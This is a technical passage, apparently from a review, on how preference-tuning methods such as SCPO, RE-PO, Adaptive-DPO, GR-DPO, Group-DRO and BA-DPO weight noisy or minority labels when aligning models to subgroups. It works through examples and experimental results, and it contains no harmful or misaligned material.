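One could defend this rule by saying that the largest disagreements contain the most information about the subgroup. But the exponential makes it very fragile. The death-penalty pair has a weight of 2.9, and the Japanese pair has a weight of about 518. If the Japanese pair is in a set with 99 pairs of weight 1, it accounts for 84% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is

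$$\frac{(99+518)^2}{99+518^2} \approx 1.4,$$

compared with 100 when all the weights are equal. A single mistaken label with a large gap could then determine most of what the model learns. SCPO's own weights can waste correct labels, but no pair can count for more than 1.

### What each version learned

The table compares the versions, using OpenAssistant as the majority model and averaging over the seven countries. The first two columns of scores are from the paper, and the rest are calculated from them and each country's contradiction rate. A reversal is a pair on which the trained model ranks the responses in the opposite order to the majority model. It is correct if the participant's label also contradicts the majority model. Random reversals would be correct about 41% of the time.

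| Training | Full test | Contradicting test | Agreeing pairs | Pairs reversed | Reversals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority model) | 58.55% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.12% | 27.37% | 87% | 19% | 59% |
| Weighting alone | 61.13% | 18.21% | 92% | 13% | 60% |
| Filtering and weighting, default | 62.72% | 40.57% | 78% | 30% | 57% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.42% | 28.69% | 88% | 19% | 63% |
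| Inverse weighting | 56.62% | 46.70% | 64% | 41% | 48% |

Weighting alone protects performance on the agreeing pairs, but partly because the model learns less of what distinguishes the subgroup. It scores nine points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the contradicting test and one point lower on the full test. Its reversals are correct about as often as those from ordinary fine-tuning, so it seems to make the same kind of changes, but fewer of them.

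The tuned version reverses about as many pairs as ordinary fine-tuning, but more of the reversals are correct. Part of this gain may come from choosing the settings on the test participants. The default version reverses about 50% more pairs than ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly fewer of those reversals are correct.

Inverse weighting does worse than the untuned majority model, by a margin that varies by country. In Chile it matches ordinary fine-tuning on the full test, at 60.0%, while in Australia it scores 47.5%, twelve points below the untuned model.

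Oh and colleagues point out that adding weights to the filter lowers the contradicting score by 22 points, which they take as evidence that weighting is critical to balanced alignment. The drop alone can't establish that, because a model that learned nothing would show a larger drop. The recovery on the full test is better evidence.

The results with Tülu 3 are less favourable. Weighting alone scores 63.01% on the full test, compared with 62.86% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.55% without training. The complete method, which combines filtering and weighting, scores 61.36%, or 61.79% when tuned, both worse than the untrained model. Inverse weighting scores 61.78%, almost the same as the tuned version. Weighting gives the best result in only three of the seven countries, although the paper says it does so "for most countries".

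One possible reason for the difference is that the weights depend on the scale of the majority model's scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but raises the death-penalty pair's weight from 0.34 to 0.58. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses, after flipping some of its labels. With DeBERTa, the same type of network as the OpenAssistant model, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, while flipping about 16% halved the average margin. Two majority models with similar accuracy can therefore produce very different weights at the same *T*. Oh and colleagues use a default of *T* = 1 for both of their majority models.

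They also tested SCPO on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who gave each answer. They compared these shares with the reward model's scores for the answers. Average similarity rose from 83.0% for the untuned majority model to 89.7% for SCPO. The comparison covers only four countries, chosen because SCPO had already done best there on PRISM. It also includes no model with ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the weights helped.

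### Does a larger gap mean a likelier error?

Oh and colleagues defend the weights with a mixture argument. Each contradicting label comes from either a real preference or an error, and they say that a real preference becomes less probable as the gap grows. To check this, let *q* be the share of pairs at a given gap on which the subgroup really disagrees with the majority model, and let *ε* be the flip rate at that gap. Among the labels that contradict the model,

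$$\frac{\text{real preferences}}{\text{errors}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The argument therefore works if *q* falls as the gap grows and *ε* stays about the same. One way for this to happen is for the subgroup's real choices to follow the majority model's own probabilities. The model gives the direct answer about the death penalty a probability of 0.25, so 25% of the subgroup would really prefer it. At a flip rate of 0.2:

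| Gap | Subgroup that really disagrees | Error share among contradicting labels | SCPO weight at *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| 1.08 | 25% | 42% | 0.34 |
| 6.25 | 0.2% | 99% | 0.002 |

Here the odds that a contradicting label is real fall in proportion to $e^{-g}$, as SCPO's weight does at *T* = 1. But if the majority model is accurate, its probabilities describe how often members of the majority choose each response. A subgroup that follows the same probabilities has no distinctive preferences, so there is no reason to tune for it under the assumption that best justifies the weights.

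The argument fails when the subgroup deeply holds a value that most people reject. Suppose the majority model favours secular answers to a set of questions about religion, with a gap of 4, while 80% of the subgroup prefer traditional answers. At a flip rate of 0.1, fewer than 3% of the contradicting labels are errors. SCPO still gives each contradicting pair a weight of 0.018, so these pairs would have almost no influence on the model, even though they are more informative about the subgroup than any near-tie.

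Errors may also be more common where the gap is small. Pan and colleagues note that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. In the small study where ten crowdworkers repeated their choices, the implied flip rates were 0.29 for "slightly better" and 0.15 for "much better". Suppose those rates apply to small and large gaps, and that the subgroup really disagrees on 30% of pairs of either kind. Then errors make up 49% of contradicting labels at small gaps but only 29% at large ones, which is the opposite of the assumption behind SCPO. The two shares would be equal only if real disagreement at large gaps fell to about 16%. This calculation assumes that pairs with a small gap under the majority model also seem close to the annotators, which may not be true.

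Oh and colleagues also say, when they introduce the weights, that labels are noisy if two responses have similar quality. Yet they interpret near-ties as subtle but genuine cultural distinctions and give them almost full weight.

Labeling errors on near-ties may be especially harmful. Wu flipped 30% of the HH-RLHF labels, in one case on the pairs with the smallest margins and in the other on the pairs with the largest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the largest-margin pairs left most of it intact. The DeBERTa model's preferred response changed on 40% of pairs after the smallest-margin flips and on 23% after the largest-margin flips.

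Wu's human experiment gives another reason for caution about single labels. Fifty crowdworkers chose between chatbot responses and then explained their choices, but on four trials each, the page showed them the rejected response as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This suggests that many of the choices were not firmly held, but the 91% is not a flip rate, because forgetting which text one chose is different from choosing wrongly.

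A large gap can come from a doubtful label or from a mistake by the majority model, and Oh and colleagues' appendices contain examples of both. In one example, a participant asked how many slices a cheesecake would make, and the response ended in a block of program code. In another, the chatbot wrote about its mother drinking wine at Christmas. The divergence values listed for these and a third example range from 129 to 205. These are probably values of $e^g$, in which case the gaps are about 5 and the participants chose responses that the majority model scored very low. Some of those labels were plausibly slips or jokes. The Japanese pair has an even larger gap, but there the majority model made the mistake.

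### What repeated labels could decide

Asking participants to label the large-gap pairs again would test whether the labels that contradict the majority model are mostly noise or mostly deliberate. If the mixture argument holds as in the table above, with a flip rate of 0.2, a participant whose label contradicts the majority model at a gap of 6.25 should contradict it again only about 20% of the time. If nearly all the original labels were deliberate, the participant should do so about 80% of the time. A few dozen pairs would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

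Oh and colleagues answer such objections partly on grounds other than error rates. They say the weights only adjust how much influence content has and do not classify it as good or bad. They also want the tuned model to keep "core global knowledge and values", and they describe dampening extreme preferences as a safeguard against entrenching biased or harmful content. On this view, a deeply held minority value should count for less even if the label is correct.

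That policy is defensible, but it differs from removing noise, and repeated labels can't settle whether to adopt it. It also requires a measure of harm. Oh and colleagues state that divergence measures only the size of a disagreement, not its content. A polite preference for traditional answers and a preference for abuse can have the same gap, and SCPO would dampen them equally.

A method called RE-PO applies the mixture argument more directly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct and update the estimate as training proceeds. If the current model gives the label a probability *p* and the annotator's labels are correct at a rate *η*, the estimate is

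$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

With *p* = 0.25 and *η* = 0.8, as for the death-penalty pair in the table, *w* is 0.57. The training loss then counts the label as correct with weight *w* and as reversed with weight 1 − *w*. For the Japanese pair, *w* would be below 0.01, so RE-PO would train almost entirely towards the response the participant rejected, whereas SCPO would ignore the pair.

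RE-PO assumes that every pair has one true preference, so it cannot distinguish a real minority taste from an error. It estimates *η* for each annotator as the average of *w* over that person's labels, so someone with consistently unusual tastes will look unreliable. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, RE-PO identified a reliable majority and a tail of annotators whose labels it discounted. With a language model as the judge, RE-PO raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate over a fixed set of responses from 36.7% to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues do not report whether the discounted annotators were careless or had different tastes.

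### Suppressing minority labels on purpose

Adaptive-DPO, a method for image generators, down-weights minority labels without using a separate majority model. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a label a minority sample if it departs from the consensus, whether by mistake or because of taste. One example is a pair of pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat". The dataset marks the right-hand picture as preferred, but 18 of the 25 people they asked preferred the left. Their method aims to suppress the preference of the other seven, even though they consider it valid but niche.

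They began by measuring the damage from wrong labels. They used DPO to tune two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has 959,000 preference pairs, after flipping a random share of the labels. ImageReward, a model that scores pictures for general appeal, rated the results:

| Labels flipped | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.87 |
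| 10% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.66 |

Without preference tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores −0.15, so flipping 20% of the labels removed about half of the gain from DPO. However, random flips resemble mistakes and are weak evidence about the effect of consistent tastes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real minority samples are distributed differently.

To find minority samples, Adaptive-DPO compares the current model with running averages of its earlier weights. Each of these *M* models has a value of Δ for a pair, the difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss (or its equivalent for image generators). Two quantities come from these values:

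$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\Delta_m), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\Delta_m-\bar\Delta)^2.$$

The first, *c*, is high when the models contradict the label, and the constant *ρ* sets how sharply *c* responds. The second, *s*, is the variance, which is high when the models' verdicts change during training. The paper calls them "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both are computed from versions of one model, not from annotators. The idea is that networks learn common patterns first, so a label is probably unusual if the model contradicts it or keeps changing its verdict.

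The product *u* = *cs* determines both a weight and a target margin:

$$W = \frac{1}{1+k_1u}, \qquad \Gamma = k_2u^2 + c_2,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[W\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\Gamma)\big].$$

When *k*₂ is negative, pairs with a small *u* have a larger target margin, so training pushes the model to be more confident on labels that look like the consensus. Suspicious pairs, those with a large *u*, have less weight and a smaller target margin.

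Because the weight depends on the product of *c* and *s*, a pair keeps most of its weight when either is near zero, even though the paper says that a large value of either is enough to mark a minority sample. At *k*₁ = 10, the value for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 has a weight of 0.17. A pair that the models contradict more strongly but very steadily, with *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.01, has a weight of 0.92.

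In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the share of flipped pairs rose steadily with *u*, so the measure picks out artificial errors. With 30% flipped, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.31 on ImageReward when trained with Adaptive-DPO and −0.05 with ordinary DPO. Much of that lead was there without added noise, when the scores were 0.43 and 0.16. Flipping 30% of labels lowered the score by 0.12 for Adaptive-DPO and 0.21 for DPO, so the two methods differ less in robustness than their scores on noisy data suggest.

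On the original labels, SDXL improved less, from 0.87 with DPO to 0.95 with Adaptive-DPO. Robust-DPO, a loss that assumes a known rate of wrong labels, reached 0.93. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried relabelling every pair by a majority vote of the original label and four automatic scorers. This raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score to 0.32, below the 0.43 it reached with Adaptive-DPO. Most of the gain came from the weights, since removing the adaptive margin lowered the score only to 0.41. Applying the same weights and margins to IPO raised its score from 0.16 to 0.33.

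All four scorers used for evaluation reward general appeal. If Adaptive-DPO removed the influence of the seven people who preferred the right-hand picture, these scores would stay the same or improve. The results support using the method when a developer wants one model that follows the consensus.

Adaptive-DPO could still be useful for subgroup tuning if a developer trained only on the subgroup's pairs. The consensus would then be the subgroup's own, so the method might suppress individual quirks while keeping preferences that most members share. Nobody has tested this. A few thousand pairs may be too few for the model to learn common patterns before it starts memorizing, and a model that starts with the majority's preferences may be slow to learn the very labels that the subgroup shares.

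### Large margins or small ones?

Studies disagree about which training pairs to choose from pooled data, partly because they use "margin" for different quantities. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish an explicit margin, the size of the difference between a reward model's two scores, from an implicit margin, the size of the difference in the language model's own preferences. Earlier studies recommended pairs with large explicit margins or pairs with small implicit ones, and these recommendations conflict when a pair's margins are both large or both small.

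Their solution is to subtract the implicit margin from the explicit one. This favours pairs whose two responses score far apart under the reward model but close together under the language model. They used this difference to select 40% of the pairs in each of two datasets, about 24,000 pairs per dataset. Models trained on these pairs beat models trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge.

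They rejected a simpler measure that would have favoured pairs on which the language model strongly contradicts the label. That measure ranked one mislabelled pair as extremely valuable because the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. GPT-4 also agreed more often with the labels of pairs chosen by the final measure. This supports treating strong contradictions cautiously, as SCPO does, but a reward model supplied the labels in these datasets, so a contradiction could not come from a person's values.

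Other work finds that pairs with small explicit margins are poor training data. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and compared pairs from different parts of the reward range. The best pairs usually had one response two standard deviations above the average and one response two standard deviations below it, and they beat the conventional selection by about three points for a Llama model. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the largest-margin pairs trained an image model faster and better than the smallest-margin pairs.

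These studies are compatible with SCPO's preference for near-ties because in both of them the scores also determine the labels. A large margin therefore means that a reward model strongly agrees with the label, and SCPO also gives such pairs full weight unless the filter has removed them. Neither study had human labels that contradicted the scores.

Djuhera and colleagues remove contradicting pairs, arguing that a pair whose rejected response scores higher pushes the model in a conflicting direction. SCPO's filter does the reverse. In a subgroup's data, Djuhera and colleagues' rule would delete every label that could teach the model something the majority model doesn't already predict.

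*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that selecting pairs that are difficult for the language model itself gave better results than an earlier margin-based method. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that a pair's value depends on the model and the training method as well as on the data. SCPO keeps each pair's weight fixed throughout training, even after the model has learned the pair.

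*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that a pair with a low margin may be a useful hard example or may have a wrong label. Its method, GAPO, nudges the model's weights in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, measures how far each pair's margin falls, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO scored 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

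Flipped pairs were over-represented among those with the lowest GAPO weights. This is hard to reconcile with the method's first-order approximation, which gives more weight to a pair that conflicts with the rest of its batch because the nudge increases that pair's margin. So it is unclear how GAPO would weight a small subgroup's pairs in a pooled dataset.

None of these measures uses the strength of the annotator's own preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on how strongly people preferred a response, and found that this greatly reduced confident mistakes. SCPO ignores PRISM's slider scores, so the Chilean participant's one-point preference about cheating gets a weight of 0.50, while the South African's 55-point preference gets 0.34. A developer could drop the pairs that Kirk and colleagues would count as ties, and restore some weight to large-gap pairs on which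 the participant had a strong preference. People use sliders differently, so it would be better to compare each score difference with that person's usual spread.

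## Giving more weight to whole subgroups

Pair weights change how much each label counts within a subgroup's own data. A developer who trains one model on data from several groups also needs to weight the groups, because a group with few pairs otherwise has little influence.

### Weighting groups by size

Let $N_g$ be the number of pairs from group *g*, *N* the total and $L_g$ the group's average loss. Ordinary pooled training minimizes

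$$\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,L_g,$$

which weights groups as a micro average does. Multiplying the loss on each pair by $N/N_g$ gives every group the same total weight, as in a macro average. In the example where 90 people choose A and 10 choose B, each B label then counts nine times as much as each A label, and the best-fitting probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Labelling errors in the smaller group also count nine times as much. With 900 pairs from one group and 100 from the other, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 360. The imbalance in PRISM is larger, with 630 US and UK participants and 47 Israelis. If everyone contributed the same number of pairs, each Israeli pair would count about 13 times as much as a US or UK one.

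A group's size is only a rough guide to whether it needs help. A model can serve a large group badly if the group's preferences are unusual or hard to learn, and giving smaller groups more weight will then make the problem worse.

### Training for the worst-served group

Ramesh and colleagues set the weights according to each group's loss instead. They call their 2024 method Group Robust Preference Optimization, or GRPO, but a well-known reinforcement-learning algorithm has the same abbreviation. The version that uses the DPO loss is GR-DPO. It looks for the policy whose worst group has the lowest loss:

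$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\,L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi).$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. For any given policy, the maximum on the right puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Rather than move all the weight at once, GR-DPO shifts it gradually during training. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a group *g* with probability $N_g/N$, and draw a random pair from it.
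2. Compute the current policy's loss ℓ on the pair, and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the policy by gradient descent on the pair's loss, with the gradient multiplied by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

Suppose the groups have 900 and 100 pairs, both weights are 0.5, and η = 0.1. At the start of DPO training, the loss on every pair is 0.693. A pair from the smaller group multiplies that group's weight by exp(0.1 × 10 × 0.693) = 2, and after rescaling the weights are 0.67 for the smaller group and 0.33 for the larger. A pair from the larger group would multiply that group's weight by only 1.08, but such pairs are drawn nine times as often, which offsets the smaller multiplier. On average, the logarithm of a group's weight, before rescaling, grows by η times the group's loss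 at each step, whatever the group's size. A group with persistently higher loss therefore gains weight exponentially.

(The paper omits the minus sign from the loss when it describes this algorithm. A developer who copied the formula literally would shift weight towards the groups with the lowest loss.)

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex, bounded losses, the gap between the policy's worst-group loss and the lowest attainable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. The guarantee covers fine-tuning a language model's last layer but not the whole network.

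The worst-group rule has to apply while the model is learning from the preference pairs. Ramesh and colleagues show that a developer gains nothing by learning rewards in the ordinary way and applying the rule only when training the policy. Their prompts include the group's identity, so the best policy for one group doesn't depend on the others, and no choice of group weights changes it.

### What the experiments found

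In simulations with two groups, 300 preference pairs and 20 random seeds, GR-DPO had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and size reweighting. Its advantage over size reweighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but had different distributions of responses, size reweighting had no effect, while GR-DPO still helped.

For the test on real data, Ramesh and colleagues used GR-IPO, the same method with the IPO loss. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The data covered 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Each pair compared a country's most popular answer with another answer chosen at random. Over five seeds, GR-IPO had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than IPO.

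GR-IPO increased the weights of the second and fifth groups, which had the lowest accuracy before preference tuning. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so reweighting by group size would have reduced its weight.

This is a favourable test because the labels contain very little noise. One person's mistake can hardly change which answer is most popular in a country. By contrast, each PRISM label usually comes from one person.

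Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that training for the worst group can be too conservative and lower average performance. They propose a parameter that trades worst-group loss against average loss, but leave open how to set it. They also say their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn.

A simple compromise of this kind minimizes λ times the worst-group loss plus (1 − λ) times the average loss. Suppose 90 people choose A, 10 choose B, and the model must give everyone the same answer. As λ increases, the best probability of A falls as 0.9(1 − λ) until it reaches 0.5. At λ = 0.25 it is about 0.68. Any λ above 4/9, including the seemingly even balance of λ = 0.5, gives the same result as training only for the worst group.

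### When high loss means noisy labels

GR-DPO treats high loss as a sign that the model serves a group badly, but noisy labels also produce high loss. If a group's flip rate is *ε*, a model that knows every real preference does best by giving each one a probability of 1 − *ε*. Its average loss is then

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon.$$

If the flips are random, a model's average loss on new pairs cannot fall below 0.325 for a group with a flip rate of 0.1, or below 0.673 for one with a flip rate of 0.4.

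Suppose a model already fits both groups as well as possible. If η = 0.1, the logarithm of the noisier group's weight still grows by 0.1 × (0.673 − 0.325) = 0.035 more than the other's at each step. After 100 steps the difference is 3.48, so the noisier group's weight has grown about 32-fold relative to the other's. If the weights started equal, the noisier group now has 97% of the total, even though the model cannot fit its preferences any better.

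This can hurt the group with cleaner labels. The worst-group loss cannot fall below 0.673, so the objective stays the same if the cleaner group's loss rises from 0.325 to 0.673. An untrained DPO model has a loss of 0.693, so GR-DPO could leave the cleaner group with a model barely better than an untrained one and still count as optimal.

GR-IPO has the same problem. At β = 0.1, the lowest possible IPO loss for a uniform flip rate ε is 100ε(1 − ε), which is 9 when ε = 0.1 and 24 when ε = 0.4.

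Real disagreement within a group also raises the lowest loss a model can reach on that group. If 60% of South Africans prefer a direct figure and 40% prefer a hedge, the lowest loss on that question is again 0.673, even with no labelling errors. Giving the group more weight would not help the model satisfy both sides with one answer.

The problem is worse if a developer treats agreeing and contradicting pairs as the two groups, hoping to improve accuracy on the contradicting ones. In the earlier set of 1,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.25, 57% of the contradicting labels are errors. A model that gives every real preference a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.92 on the contradicting pairs and 0.37 on the agreeing ones. At η = 0.1, the weight of the contradicting pairs would grow about 230-fold relative to that of the agreeing pairs in 100 steps.

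One remedy is to subtract each group's floor from its loss, so that a group gains weight only when the model could serve it better. This requires a good estimate of each group's flip rate. The earlier range of 0.12 to 0.31 corresponds to a floor between 0.37 and 0.62, so a developer would need many more repeated labels, collected separately in each group, and would also have to allow for disagreement within each group.

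### Large networks can fit every group

The noise-floor calculation assumes that the model does not memorize its training labels. If it memorizes them, the training loss can approach zero in every group, and group weights have little effect. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using Group-DRO, the classifier method that GR-DPO builds on.

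The experiments used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a word such as "never" usually signals a contradiction. Each group is a combination of the correct answer and the clue, such as waterbirds on land.

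Models trained in the ordinary way classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group, but accuracy in the worst group was much lower on test data. The table gives the percentage correct in the worst group for ordinary training and Group-DRO, with and without stronger regularization (measures that stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly).

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
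|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group-DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group-DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group-DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group-DRO gives no improvement without stronger regularization. Their results on CelebA and MultiNLI support this, but on Waterbirds Group-DRO gained 17 points under the standard settings. Adding a strong penalty on large weights or stopping early produced larger gains, which they report as 10 to 40 points across the three datasets. With early stopping, Group-DRO's average accuracy was one to three points lower than that of ordinary training.

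Regularization without group weights greatly reduced performance on the worst group in both image datasets. When a model can't fit every example, it fails on the rare ones first. A developer who stops pooled preference tuning early to prevent overfitting could therefore harm a small subgroup while the average score looks fine.

The weight penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. For MultiNLI, the only language dataset, a stronger penalty did not help, and only early stopping did.

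Even with a strong penalty, the model's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. To allow for this gap, Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.1 for a group of 100 and 0.03 for a group of 900. The adjustment gives small groups even more weight, which is risky if their labels are also noisy.

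Without regularization, a model trained on noisy preference data can memorize the errors in every group, so the weights have little effect. Regularization prevents this, but a noisy group's loss then stays high and its weight keeps growing. Sagawa and colleagues' groups were rare but did not have especially noisy labels, so their gains may not carry over to contradicting pairs.

### Very small groups

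The groups in PRISM are small enough to make the choice of settings unreliable too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Group-DRO on image classifiers that had already learned to rely on a misleading clue. In eight of their nine tests, the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images each.

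Group-DRO raised average accuracy across groups in all nine tests, but it did not always help the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3% in a task with artificial squares and from 9.2% to 53.9% in one with tissue samples from two hospitals. In a task about recognizing smiles, it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

When Delzer and Bender repeated the smile test with group labels from an automatic method, worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, even though only 20% of the labels in one of the small groups were right. Less accurate labels should not produce a better model, and Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mostly to the tiny validation groups. A group with two validation images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing a model by its validation score is close to guessing. Seven Israelis in a validation set would supply more than two pairs, but those pairs would reflect only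 seven people's tastes.

### Shrinking small groups towards a common model

Instead of giving a small group more weight, a developer can let it borrow data from the others. The model then has a common component, which it learns from everyone, and a deviation for each group:

$$r_g(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + d_g(x,y).$$

A penalty on large deviations keeps $d_g$ near zero unless the group's data clearly support a larger deviation. The penalty is equally strong for every group, but the data's influence grows with the number of pairs, so small groups stay closer to the common model.

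Estimating a single percentage shows how this works. Suppose that, on average across countries, 60% of people prefer a direct answer to a hedge, and that national shares vary around this with a standard deviation of 5 points. In one country, 30 of 40 labels (75%) favour the direct answer. The sampling variance of that figure is about 0.6 × 0.4 / 40 = 0.006, and the variance between countries is 0.05² = 0.0025. The best linear estimate moves from the common 60% towards the observed 75% by the fraction

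$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0025+0.006}\approx 0.29,$$

which gives 64%. If the country had more or fewer labels with the same 75% share, the estimate would change:

| Labels from the country | Fraction of the difference kept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 61% |
| 40 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 400 | 0.81 | 72% |

If countries vary this much, shrinkage reduces the typical error with 40 labels from 7.7 points to 4.2. But that is an average over countries, and the error is larger for unusual ones. If a country's true share is 75%, the shrunk estimate from 40 labels will average about 64%, while the unshrunk estimate would average 75%. Shrinkage therefore tends to understate the preferences of the small groups that differ most from everyone else.

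For the same reason, shrinkage protects well against reversal. To turn the common score $r_0$ into $-k r_0$, the deviation would have to be $-(1+k)r_0$, which is larger in magnitude than the common score, and the penalty discourages deviations that large. Unlike SCPO's weights, shrinkage dampens a preference more when less evidence supports it, so a preference that hundreds of people in a subgroup share can survive even if it is far from the majority's.

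### Separating a shared bias from individual ones

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, divide annotators' preferences into a shared part and individual deviations, although their purpose is to remove a bias. The developer names an attribute that should not affect quality, such as length or a name that suggests the writer's gender. Each annotator *k* has a number $\theta_k$ for how much they favour responses with that attribute, made up of a shared mean and a personal deviation:

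$$\theta_k = \bar\theta + e_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta + b_k)\big].$$

The term $b_k$ equals $\theta_k$ if only the chosen response has the attribute, $-\theta_k$ if only the rejected one has it, and zero otherwise. If an annotator has $\theta_k = 1$ and the margin is zero, a choice in favour of the attribute updates the policy with weight σ(−1) = 0.27, and a choice against it with weight σ(1) = 0.73. Ordinary DPO would give both choices a weight of 0.5.

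The labels show how the annotators' biases differ from one another but not how large their mean bias is, because adding a constant to the attribute's true value and subtracting it from everyone's bias gives exactly the same predictions. For example, collecting more labels of this kind cannot determine whether everyone is biased towards long answers or long answers are better. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was under the reference policy.

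To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues signed chatbot responses with names that suggest a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, labelled pairs of these responses with a known bias towards women's names and Black-coded names, except that one class had the opposite bias on race. The table gives the probability that the trained model signs with such a name, for models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The BA-DPO row is for the version with both a shared mean and deviations.

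| Training | Woman's name, 0.5B | Black-coded name, 0.5B | Woman's name, 8B | Black-coded name, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Group-DRO with DPO | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| BA-DPO | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The versions of BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, while Group-DRO removed 4% to 18%. Changing the groups' weights does little about a bias that most groups share. On MultiPref, which has real annotators, DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens. BA-DPO removed about half of that increase, while Group-DRO made the answers slightly longer than DPO did.

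These results don't show that BA-DPO would serve a subgroup better. The policy's input doesn't include who labelled a pair, so its output can't reflect the personal deviations, and a version with only the shared bias produced nearly the same policy. The deviations did help predict people's labels. They correlated at 0.95 or more with the planted biases, whereas a single shared bias predicted the dissenting class's choices on race no better than chance.

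BA-DPO can also include an offset for each known class of annotators, as a level between the shared mean and the personal deviations. To serve a subgroup, a developer could keep that subgroup's offset in the reward and include the user's subgroup in the policy's input. Ferrara and colleagues did not test this use.

The loss also contains no penalty on the deviations. If an annotator chooses the longer response every time, the estimated bias grows without limit, just as a DPO margin does on a unanimous pair. A standard quadratic penalty (half the square of $\theta_k$) would stop this. With the margin held at zero, the estimated probability of choosing the longer response again would then be 0.76 for an annotator who chose it five times out of five, and 0.94 for one who chose it 50 times out of 50.

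### Normalizing rewards within groups

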